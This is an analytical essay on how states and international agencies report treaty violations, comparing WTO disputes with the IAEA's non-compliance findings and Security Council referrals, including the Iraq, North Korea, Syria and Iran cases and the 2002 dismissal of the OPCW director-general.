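If this account is right, states should complain often when the losses are their own and a successful complaint benefits them directly. Both conditions hold in the World Trade Organization (WTO). When one member puts an illegal tariff on another's steel, the exporting country's steelmakers lose sales and press their government to act. They can often supply the evidence and sometimes help with legal costs.

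The complaining member first asks for consultations. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, it can request a panel of trade experts to rule on it. The panel goes ahead unless every member, including the complainant, agrees to stop it. If the other side loses and does not comply, the WTO can authorize the complainant to raise tariffs on that side's goods, up to the value of the harm the complainant has suffered. In the terms of the example, one state has a large *v* and a fair *p*, and other members' free-riding hardly matters.

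WTO members have opened more than 600 disputes, while the CWC's procedure for challenge inspections has never been used. The voting rule alone cannot explain this difference, because the two rules are similar. Opponents must gather the votes to block a WTO panel, just as they must to block a challenge inspection.

The WTO's experience also supports the theory. From December 2019 its appeals body had too few members to hear cases, because the United States had blocked new appointments. A losing government could then avoid a binding result by appealing to a body that could not rule. WTO members opened nearly 40 disputes in 2018 but only five in 2020, and the yearly number stayed at around ten or fewer through 2024. The pandemic probably contributed to the drop in 2020, and American steel tariffs had made 2018 unusually busy. But the number of disputes did not recover when trade did, which suggests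 that the weaker remedy mattered.

Cost matters too. Among the least developed countries, only Bangladesh has ever opened a WTO dispute, over Indian duties on batteries. Members are also much less keen to litigate when a violation harms many of them slightly. Many governments report their subsidies late or not at all, which makes the system less transparent, but no member loses enough from a missing report to bring a case.

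The comparison with trade is imperfect because governments publish their tariffs, whereas an illegal weapons programme is secret. A trade complainant can usually prove the facts from official documents and then argue about the law. Trade also produces far more measures to complain about. The WTO's record therefore shows that states will complain under favourable conditions, but not how much of the difference in the number of complaints comes from concentrated losses and how much from easily available evidence.

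### Does silence mean compliance?

Defenders of unused procedures argue that the possibility of an inspection can deter violations. A government considering a secret chemical weapons plant knows that inspectors could arrive at short notice, and may decide against building it. The treaty's members would then see no violation and no request for an inspection, even though the procedure had worked. A procedure may also go unused because few governments wanted the banned weapons anyway, as was probably true of the Seabed Treaty.

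Counting complaints cannot show which of these explanations is correct. The count depends on how many violations occur, what share of them some state detects, and what share of those a state then reports formally. If any of the three is zero, the count is zero. A higher count would not necessarily mean better enforcement either. Zyberi and Salama (2023), in *The Influence of Politics on the Work of the UN Human Rights*, note that states have often used human rights as an instrument of foreign policy, so some complaints may reflect a quarrel between states more than a violation.

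Independent information about violations can rule out some explanations for why states do not use a complaint procedure. Human rights offer the clearest case, because individuals can complain too. The UN committee that oversees the civil and political rights covenant has upheld complaints from many individuals, yet no state has used the covenant's interstate procedure, so its disuse plainly does not mean that states are complying. For chemical weapons, OPCW investigators have attributed attacks to Syrian government forces, so the lack of challenge inspections cannot mean that every party kept to the treaty. However, the parties had other ways to investigate Syria, so the fact that they did not request a challenge inspection does not prove that they ignored the problem.

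Deterrence is harder to establish. The best evidence would come from the would-be violator, such as records showing that officials cancelled or scaled down a programme because they feared an inspection. Defectors and archives occasionally supply such evidence, usually decades later. If declassified papers showed that a government had good evidence of a violation, considered a formal complaint and dropped it to protect a source or a trade deal, they would directly support the explanation that states hold back because accusing others would harm their own interests.

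Inspections that do not require an accusation would be more useful than either kind of archive. If inspectors chose some sites at random, they could estimate the rate of cheating from the violations they found, whether or not any state was willing to complain. That estimate would cover only the sites on the inspectors' list, however, and a state hiding a weapons plant will not have declared it.

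## How does an inspector's finding become a report to the Security Council?

The IAEA's inspectors visit nuclear sites routinely, so they can look for violations without waiting for one government to accuse another. Article XII.C of the agency's Statute sets out what should happen if they find one. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, examined every case the agency had handled until then and concluded that none had followed the article's procedure exactly.

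### Where the Statute leaves no choice

The central passage of Article XII.C uses the word "shall" four times:

1. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the director-general.
2. The director-general "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board "shall call upon" the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred".
4. The Board "shall report the non-compliance" to all members of the agency, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

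Read literally, the Statute means an inspector could start a case that nobody could stop before it reached the Board. The Board's discretion comes from the phrase "which it finds to have occurred". It has to demand a remedy and report the state only after finding non-compliance, which the Statute doesn't define.

The agreements that put safeguards into practice have looser rules on reporting. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. Paragraph 19 of that agreement says the Board "may" report a state if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

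Findlay sees this "may" as a move away from automatic reporting. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, disagrees. Citing a 1984 review of the negotiations, he argues that the drafters wanted to let the Board act on strong suspicion, since it would rarely be able to prove diversion, and did not mean to let it withhold a finding from the Council. Carlson's history is probably right, because American participants wrote the review and negotiators from other countries checked it. But on either reading, the Board can avoid a report by not making a finding.

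The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also uses "shall", but its political bodies' duty to refer covers only cases of "particular gravity". The IAEA's Statute has no such threshold, so even a small breach should go to the Security Council once the Board has found it. Under the CWC, governments can acknowledge a breach and still deal with it among themselves if they don't consider it grave enough to refer. The CWC also requires the referral to include "relevant information and conclusions", which Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute does not.

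If a state does not correct a breach within a reasonable time, the IAEA's Board can itself cut off the agency's assistance, ask for equipment back or suspend the state's membership rights. It seldom does so, because a state under pressure may leave the agency. In June 1994 the Board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea, and North Korea withdrew three days later.

### What happens before the Board hears of a case

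Today, an inspector who notices a mismatch usually raises it first with the plant operator or a national official. If they can't explain it, the inspector tells a section head, who passes it up to the deputy director-general for safeguards, a post the Statute does not mention. The deputy gives the director-general a monthly list of unresolved problems. Most are minor, such as broken equipment.

The deputy must decide which problems might be a violation, sometimes over a very small amount of material. The first gap inspectors found in North Korea was 60 grams, less than the 100 grams that technically counted as a discrepancy. Safeguards staff debated it at length before telling the director-general. Many suspicions now begin with the agency's analysts rather than an inspector. The analysts study satellite images, scientific publications and intelligence from member states.

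The director-general then has options that Article XII.C does not provide. He can call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or visit the capital. His staff may ask for a "visit" to a site instead of an inspection, because it sounds less serious. These steps let a government correct an honest mistake quietly, and they spare the agency embarrassment if its own staff were wrong. Carlson confirms that the secretariat has settled some less serious cases of undeclared material without involving the Board. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it was right to do that.

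If the director-general reports to the Board, he may do so orally, in writing or both. His experts usually brief the members beforehand, which also lets the secretariat find out how willing the members are to act.

### Avoiding the word "non-compliance"

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director-general until 1997, used the word "non-compliance" in his reports on Iraq, Romania and North Korea. In 2003 his successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked the agency's lawyers whether he had to use it for Iran. They advised that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and what to call it, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. According to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay 2016), the secretariat did not use "non-compliance" for Iran or in any later case.

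Findlay approves of the secretariat not using the word "non-compliance", because the Board then has to take responsibility for declaring a violation. Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department at the time, considers the choice of word irrelevant, but he records in *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* that Iran took advantage of it. Iran claimed that the Board had no legal basis to report it because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance". This argument was weak, but the secretariat could have prevented it by using the Statute's word.

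### How does the Board recognize non-compliance?

By 2010 the Board had made five findings. In his article for the Arms Control Association, Jenkins identified features they had in common: undeclared work related to producing plutonium or enriched uranium, material kept outside safeguards, concealment, signs that the breach was deliberate, and grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to make nuclear weapons. Board members had asked for evidence or reasonable suspicion, but not proof. Jenkins thinks they can use these cases much as judges use precedents, though he admits the Board doesn't explain its reasons.

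Goldschmidt proposes a firmer rule, under which any special report on a single country would count as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly said otherwise. The secretariat might respond by moving awkward cases into its annual report on all countries, the *Safeguards Implementation Report*, which the agency does not publish. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, because staff would not risk covering up what might later prove to be a secret programme.

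Jenkins opposes a precise definition of non-compliance because he fears that a majority of the Board could use it to excuse a dangerous violation that the definition's drafters had not foreseen. Goldschmidt's rule avoids much of this problem because it concerns only how the Board should treat the secretariat's report. The Board could still choose not to make a formal finding.

### The record up to 2011

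The table lists the eight states whose violations the secretariat reported to the Board between 1991 and 2011. Votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| State | Board's decision | How the breach came to light | Vote | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Non-compliance, July 1991 | Inspections ordered by the Council after the Gulf War | 31–1–3 | Condemned the breach; had already ordered Iraq to disarm |
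| Romania | Non-compliance, June 1992 | A new government reported its predecessor | No vote | None |
| North Korea | Non-compliance, April 1993 | Inspectors' samples contradicted its declaration | 28–2–4 | Called on it to comply; imposed sanctions only after its 2006 nuclear test |
| Libya | Non-compliance, March 2004 | Talks with the United States and the United Kingdom | No vote | Welcomed Libya's cooperation |
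| South Korea | No finding, November 2004 | The government disclosed past experiments | No vote | Not reported to the Council |
| Egypt | No finding, 2005 | The agency noticed clues in published documents | No vote | Not reported to the Council |
| Iran | Non-compliance, September 2005; reported February 2006 | Public allegations by an opposition group in 2002 | 22–1–12, then 27–3–5 | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, then imposed sanctions |
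| Syria | Non-compliance, June 2011 | An Israeli air strike, then American intelligence | 17–6–11 | Discussed the case but took no action |

Inspectors have been more useful for checking suspicions than for raising them. The agency's routine work uncovered only two of the eight breaches, North Korea's and Egypt's. In the other six cases, the first clear sign came from a war, an air strike, an opposition group, diplomatic talks or the state itself.

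Authors count these cases differently. Carlson counts six, and so do Fisher and Mayhew in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, because they include only states that the Board reported to the Security Council. Findlay counts eight, adding South Korea and Egypt, because he includes every state that the secretariat reported to the Board for violating its safeguards agreement.

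Even the count of eight leaves out an earlier warning. In September 1981 the director-general told the Board that the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from a reactor in India and another in Pakistan. He said he was not reporting a breach. Both governments accepted additional safeguards, and the agency regained effective verification. Neither country had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which an inability to verify can be enough for a report to the Council.

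### Iraq and Romania: two unusual beginnings

In Iraq's case, the Security Council acted before the agency's Board did. Fisher and Mayhew note that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, sometimes in facilities next to the ones it had declared. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and told Blix to carry out the nuclear inspections. The Council gave the task to Blix personally to keep the Board out, because Iraq was a Board member and the United States feared that Iraq and its supporters would obstruct decisions.

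According to David Kay, one of the inspectors, the report on the first inspection would have affirmed that the Iraqis "have nothing". Before the agency issued the report, inspectors discovered undeclared weapons work during a second inspection.

Blix then wrote two reports. He gave the Council the evidence without a conclusion about compliance, and he told the Board, which was still responsible for Iraq's safeguards agreement, that Iraq had not complied with it. The Board agreed in July 1991, with only Iraq voting against, and reported the breach to the Council, which already knew about it.

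Ending the case took much longer, partly because the Statute has no procedure for declaring a state compliant again. By 1997 Blix thought the nuclear side of Iraq's disarmament was essentially complete. The United States wanted to keep more questions open, while China, France and Russia wanted the agency to limit itself to monitoring. The secretariat refused both requests. The Council ended the agency's special mandate in 2007 without declaring Iraq compliant. It lifted the remaining sanctions related to weapons of mass destruction in December 2010, after the director-general praised Iraq's cooperation in a letter.

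Romania's case took about two months. In April 1992 its new government asked for a special inspection, a visit outside the normal schedule. Officials had discovered that Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. Inspectors confirmed this in May, and Blix told the Board in June that even a very small quantity did not excuse a failure to declare it. The chair announced the next day that the Board was satisfied with Romania's corrections and wanted the Council told "for information purposes". ElBaradei later wrote that the new government had wanted to discredit the former communist president.

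### Libya, South Korea and Egypt: serious breaches without punishment

Libya's violation was far more serious. It had bought enrichment technology and obtained documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. After negotiating with the United States and the United Kingdom, it admitted this in 2003 and agreed to give the programme up. On 10 March 2004 the Board found Libya non-compliant, praised its cooperation and reported the matter to the Council "for information purposes only".

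Libya's case shows that a report to the Council need not lead to punishment. Findlay writes that the Council took the hint and did not act, but Goldschmidt records that it met on 22 April and that its president issued a statement welcoming Libya's cooperation. The United States eased its sanctions the same month, and Libya took a seat on the Council in January 2008.

Eight months after the Libyan decision, the Board considered undeclared nuclear experiments in South Korea. Scientists at the country's atomic energy research institute had enriched uranium with lasers and separated plutonium. The government discovered the experiments while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency more information and access. ElBaradei called the failure to report this work "a matter of serious concern", but the Board adopted no resolution.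 In a summary, its chair shared the concern, noted that the quantities were not significant and welcomed the government's help.

The South Korean government said it had neither known of nor approved the experiments. Goldschmidt notes that it had initially taken steps that looked like attempts at concealment. He thinks politics played a dominant role in the Board's decision. South Korea was taking part in talks about North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Board had not yet found Iran non-compliant for much more serious violations.

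The Board treated Egypt the same way in 2005. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Its scientists had also irradiated and dissolved small amounts of uranium and thorium between 1990 and 2003. Egypt explained that it had not understood its obligations, and its scientists had published some of the work. Goldschmidt replies that if publication were an excuse, any state could defend a secret experiment by pointing to an article about it.

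Jenkins defends both outcomes because neither case threatened international peace and security, and he thinks later events confirmed this for South Korea. Still, he thinks a formal finding on South Korea would have set a usefully low threshold for future cases. Carlson blames weak regulation and poor training in both countries.

Jenkins's test is sensible, but the Board did not apply it to Romania. It reported Romania to the Security Council because of 100 milligrams of plutonium that Romania itself had disclosed, but later did not report Egypt, which had conducted undeclared experiments for more than a decade. The Board could have reported South Korea and Egypt for information only, as it had reported Libya. In 2009, Goldschmidt still wanted it to correct the record this way.

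### Syria: the agency against a cleared site

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States gave the agency its intelligence on the building in April 2008, and claimed that it had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. ElBaradei criticized Israel for bombing the site before his inspectors could examine it, and complained that the agency had received the information too late.

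Inspectors visited Dair Alzour in June 2008 and took samples, which contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium that matched nothing Syria had declared. Syria suggested that the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely. According to Goldschmidt, Syria also cleared and levelled ground and removed large containers shortly after the agency asked for access. It then refused to let the inspectors return to the site or see three other locations that might have been connected with it.

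Goldschmidt wanted the Board to demand access in November 2008 and to seek a special inspection if Syria had not complied within 30 days, but the Board did not do so. Fisher and Mayhew report that the agency has not invoked its right to a special inspection since 1993, when North Korea refused one, and that the procedure has become highly politicized. If Syria had also refused a special inspection, the Board could have based a finding on the refusal alone, without first deciding what the building had been.

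The secretariat instead kept reporting to the Board, and Syria kept withholding most of what the secretariat asked for. In May 2011 ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. In his report he repeated a principle the agency had set out in the 1990s, that because absolute proof is impossible, inspectors have to draw reasonable inferences from all the information they have.

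On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria non-compliant and decided to report it to the Council. Only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution, but it passed because six voted against and abstentions did not count. China and Russia both voted against it, and Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace.

Findlay suggests that support for such resolutions had fallen since the 31 votes against Iraq because of the growing division between Western and non-aligned countries, solidarity among the accused states, and more complex and ambiguous evidence. The last reason applies to Syria, where the inspectors had uranium particles and images of the building but had never seen it intact.

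The Council discussed Syria at a closed meeting in July 2011 and adopted neither a resolution nor a statement. It could have demanded access to the other three locations and an explanation of where the reactor's fuel was to come from, even though, as Russia pointed out, the destroyed reactor no longer posed a danger. Syria eventually allowed the agency to take samples at three locations thought to be connected with the reactor. In 2025 the agency reported that it had found uranium particles at one of them.

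### What does an agency add?

An agency can start investigating before anyone has made an accusation and continue after the case has gone to the Council. Inspectors kept working in Iran after its referral in 2006, and for several years only Japan received more inspections than Iran did. By contrast, when Russia made its case against Ukraine in 2022, no international body had a standing right to enter the laboratories in question. But an agency's access depends on the state. North Korea ended its cooperation with the IAEA in 2009, and since then the agency has had to rely mostly on commercial satellite images and published sources.

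Regular inspections also produce a written record that other governments can check for contradictions. By 2015 the secretariat had written about 65 reports on Iraq, 57 on North Korea, 53 on Iran and 15 on Syria. All the reports on Iraq and Iran are public, but only about 40 per cent of those on North Korea are.

The secretariat's duty to report also means that no single government has to make the accusation. Inspectors have no trade or alliances to lose, and the director-general can put a case before the Board even when every member would prefer to avoid it. Governments still have to propose and vote for a resolution, but they can share that responsibility, as the seventeen states that sponsored the one on Iraq did.

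The decision still depends on governments. The secretariat described failures by Syria, South Korea and Egypt to report nuclear material, but the Board found only Syria non-compliant. The facts explain some of that difference, since Syria had apparently built a reactor and then obstructed the inspectors. But the Board has no written criteria for non-compliance, so it is unclear how much of the difference the facts explain.

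Findlay does not want to reduce the Board's discretion. He doubts that anyone could write a definition that would settle marginal cases, and thinks the agency needs room for diplomacy. His recommendations concern how well it reports:

- The secretariat should supply analysis as well as data and state its doubts, but leave the finding to the Board.
- Member states should pay for better verification technology, and for well-trained staff.
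- They should choose a director-general with political and diplomatic skill, since he is the agency's public face in a crisis.
- The agency should publish the *Safeguards Implementation Report* and include more detail about how individual states have performed.
- It should update and circulate a 2009 note that explains how the secretariat drafts its reports.

Publishing the annual report would probably make the most difference. Outsiders could then see more of the problems that never reach the Board as separate cases, and ask why only some states received a special report. The agency has traditionally kept safeguards information confidential, so some governments might share less if they expected publicity. But Goldschmidt, who also wants the report to name more states, says that naming uncooperative states has often had a good effect, even though only member states can read the report.

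## Does an agency take the politics out of referral?

The IAEA's Board has reported Iran to the Security Council twice, in February 2006 and in September 2026. Each time, inspectors had spent years gathering evidence, and the Board had found Iran non-compliant months before it agreed to report the breach. Russia and China voted for the report in 2006 and for the sanctions that followed. In 2026 they voted against the report, and a week later they vetoed the monitoring of sanctions on Iran.

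An agency does not take the politics out of a referral, but it does force governments to exert their influence separately on the inspectors' fact-finding, in the Board's vote and in the Council. In Iran's case, they seem to have affected the fact-finding much less than the votes.

### From hidden sites to a report, 2002–2006

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003. ElBaradei, then director-general, began reporting to the Board the next month, as he recalled in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). By November 2003 he had told the Board that Iran had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in small amounts without declaring either.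 Iran had concealed its fuel programme for 18 years, according to Dawn's *IAEA refers Iran to Security Council*.

The Board criticized Iran but did not find it non-compliant. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and a referral might have ended their talks. Langenbach writes in an issue brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that the three governments wanted "objective guarantees" that Iran would not misuse its programme for military purposes, and eventually an end to enrichment. The United States wanted to go to the Council sooner.

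In August 2005 Iran restarted uranium conversion, which prepares uranium for enrichment, and its talks with European governments broke down. On 24 September the IAEA Board found Iran non-compliant. Its resolution, GOV/2005/77, cites the breaches that ElBaradei had described in November 2003. The Board had known about them for 22 months, but acted only when the negotiating governments lost patience.

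Venezuela cast the only negative vote, and the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists 12 abstentions. Dawn reports that Russia and China had strongly opposed the draft but abstained. The resolution required a report to the Council but set no date, which probably helped to win their abstentions. Iran could still avoid penalties by halting conversion and cooperating fully with inspectors, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2005).

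In January 2006 Iran broke the agency's seals at Natanz and resumed research on enrichment. The Council's five permanent members then agreed in London that the Board should report Iran, but the Council should wait until March to act. On 4 February, 133 days after the finding, the Board approved the report. Only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against it.

The Council issued a statement in March and in July made a binding demand that Iran suspend enrichment. On 23 December it imposed sanctions in resolution 1737, which also set up a committee to oversee them, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). This was almost 11 months after the Board's report. The Council tightened the sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010, each time with Russian and Chinese votes, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Iran had also responded to the Board's report by ending its voluntary application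 of the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost some of their access just as the Council took up the case.

### The second round, 2015–2026

Politics in the Board can help an accused state as well as harm it. In 2015 Iran and six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. That December the agency reported that before the end of 2003 Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb. Iran had not fully answered the inspectors' questions, but the Board closed the matter by consensus, presumably to protect the deal.

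Four years later inspectors found particles of processed uranium at a site Iran had never declared. The Board adopted five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate, and in the last it asked for a comprehensive report. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi delivered the report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), on 31 May 2025.

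Grossi concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, three sites that had been part of a secret programme until the early 2000s. Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 and then moved it to an unknown place. His inspectors could not tell whether the uranium had been used up, had been mixed with declared stocks or was still outside safeguards.

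The Board based its finding of 12 June 2025 on this report. The text, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), does not claim that Iran was building a weapon. The Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material constituted non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, and that the case raised questions within the Council's competence. It put off deciding when to report the breach and what the report should contain.

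Nineteen of the Board's 35 members voted in favour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. SpaceWar reports that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against and 11 states abstained. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote because they were behind on their contributions.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later asked whether states were using the agency as political cover for attacks, according to *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* (Tehran Times). An operation of that size takes months to prepare, so the vote is very unlikely to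 have caused it. But a limited finding about cooperation could make an attack look more justified. Within days of the vote, Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

### How sanctions returned without a referral

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, a year before the Board reported Iran to the Council. Resolution 2231, in which the Council had endorsed the nuclear deal, contained a procedure called *snapback*. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end the relief but not to stop the sanctions from returning.

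Britain, France and Germany sent their notification in August 2025. On 19 September, four Council members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to wait six months (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions, which include an arms embargo and asset freezes, returned on 27 September (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*).

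This was closer to a state complaint than to an agency referral, because three governments started the process on their own judgment. But they relied on the agency for evidence. France cited the agency's reports before the vote, and the British delegate later told the Council that more than 60 of them had detailed Iran's nuclear escalation over six years, according to a United Nations transcript.

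### Why the second report took 454 days

In November 2025 the Board asked Iran for information about its enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the Board adopted another resolution, again without a referral, although Western officials had discussed including one (JNS, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, 2026). The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September, 454 days after the finding.

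Sources disagree on that interval. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, which would make the gap about three months. A Reuters report in the Straits Times and an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, both date it to June 2025. The Board's resolutions confirm the 2025 date. The Board made the finding on 12 June 2025 and merely recalled it on 10 June 2026, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

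The four sponsors, Britain, France, Germany and the United States, probably had several reasons to wait. American and Iranian officials were negotiating in June 2025, and the Board expressed support for their talks in the same resolution. By the end of September 2025 the Council's old sanctions were back, so a referral after that would have added less. Russia and China were also widely expected to block new measures.

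In the table, votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| What started the investigation | An opposition group's disclosure in August 2002 | Uranium particles found in 2019 |
| Finding of non-compliance | 24 September 2005 (22–1–12) | 12 June 2025 (19–3–11) |
| Report to the Council | 4 February 2006 (27–3–5) | 9 September 2026 (23–3–8) |
| Interval | 133 days | 454 days |
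| Russian and Chinese votes in the Board | Abstained, then voted in favour | Voted against both times |
| Main events at the Council in the next ten weeks | A statement calling on Iran to suspend enrichment | A veto of the sanctions monitoring panel and a briefing by Grossi |

### What do Iran, Russia and China object to?

On the day of the vote, Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis and risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association.

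Iran mainly argues that it has not violated anything. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the circumstances described as violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the Board's finding, which was made the day before the first bombs fell and concerns Iran's conduct since 2019.

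The argument is stronger about access after the bombing. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said that air strikes had made safe visits to the damaged sites "materially impossible", the Los Angeles Times reports. The American diplomat Jennifer Locetta replied that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine, "a worse and more constant war zone", according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. But Ukraine wanted the inspectors there, and the United States was itself bombing Iran, whose sites it wanted opened.

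Iran also withheld written information about its uranium, which danger to inspectors does not explain. The Iranian news agency ABNA's *روس اور چین نے ایران کا جوہری کیس سلامتی کونسل میں بھیجنے* (2026) offers a different explanation, repeating a claim that Western governments want to learn how much damage they did so that they can plan more effective strikes. ABNA gives no evidence that Grossi wants inspections for this purpose. Still, a government at war has an obvious reason to hide the location of its most valuable material from the countries bombing it.

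The legal objection rests mostly on resolution 2231. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that the resolution had expired in October 2025 and that neither the Council nor the agency should still be examining Iran's nuclear file. Even if he is right about the sanctions, the Board's power to report non-compliance comes from the agency's Statute, and Iran's safeguards agreement does not expire with the nuclear deal. The objection is therefore much more relevant to the dispute over snapback than to the referral.

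Baghaei also pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the report or withheld support. Twelve of the 35 members did not vote for it, including one that could not vote because of arrears. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) had made a similar complaint twenty years earlier, calling that year's vote evidence of pressure by certain powers and of a lack of international consensus. But the Statute does not require consensus. Other governments can learn from a divided vote how much support a report has, but little about whether the inspectors measured the uranium correctly.

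### The double standard

Another complaint is that the agency holds Iran to rules that do not apply to some of its rivals. Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. The agency's agreements with these three countries cover only certain facilities or material, so its inspectors have no general right to look for undeclared work. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* quotes Iran's UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, as complaining of "an established double standard" that shields the aggressor and criticizes the victim, though he was referring chiefly to the Council's silence about the attacks on Iran.

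The Board can't find a state in breach of an obligation it never accepted. The agency's General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can at least call on such a state to accept more obligations. In 2009 it passed a resolution, by 49 votes to 45, urging Israel to join the treaty, but a similar resolution failed the following year.

This is a strong criticism of the wider system, because states that accepted inspections can be referred for hiding grams of uranium, while states that refused them can build an arsenal without being referred. It is a weak defence of Iran, which accepted the obligations and received help with civilian nuclear technology as a member of the agency. The Board's lenient treatment of South Korea and Egypt is better evidence that it has itself been unfair, because both countries had the same kind of agreement as Iran.

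### Did politics distort the facts?

The sponsors reply that the agency built its case over many years. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), they argued that the Board's action upheld the integrity of safeguards and that states "will be held to account" if they do not meet their obligations. The sponsors clearly have an interest in the outcome, but they were not the only source of the facts. Inspectors took samples in Iran, compared them with Iran's declarations and repeatedly gave it the chance to explain the differences.

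The inspectors have also reported facts that helped Iran. Some of the most alarming evidence in 2003 was particles of highly enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment, which could have meant that Iran was already making bomb material. Iran said the contamination had come with second-hand parts from abroad. In September 2005, weeks before the Board's finding, ElBaradei reported that test results tended to support this explanation for most of the particles. In 2015 the agency said it had no credible indications of weapons-related work in Iran after 2009. A secretariat that simply served Western governments would probably have worded both conclusions less favourably to Iran.

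Russia and China have called Grossi's reports political, but in public they have argued mostly about the law, the timing and the sponsors' motives. They would make a stronger case against the fact-finding if they offered an innocent explanation for the uranium at Turquzabad, or identified a measurement that another laboratory could repeat.

Governments can still influence what the inspectors examine and when they report. Grossi wrote his comprehensive report of May 2025 because the Board had asked for it six months earlier, and it gave the states that wanted a finding a single document to cite. Those states could benefit from the timing without changing any of the facts in the report.

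### Pressure on the heads of agencies

The easiest way to influence an agency's staff may be to threaten its director-general. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW in 1997, and its members unanimously appointed him to a second term in 2000. The United States began a campaign to remove him less than a year into that term, accusing him of mismanaging money and staff and of pursuing ill-considered initiatives.

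Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspections and might have weakened the American case for war. The United States denied that this was its motive. The OPCW did have a serious budget crisis, but the timing made Bustani's explanation plausible.

In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani. The motion needed 28 votes but got only 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then requested a special session of the conference of all parties, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. If the conference had required two thirds of all parties present, including those that abstained, he would have kept his post.

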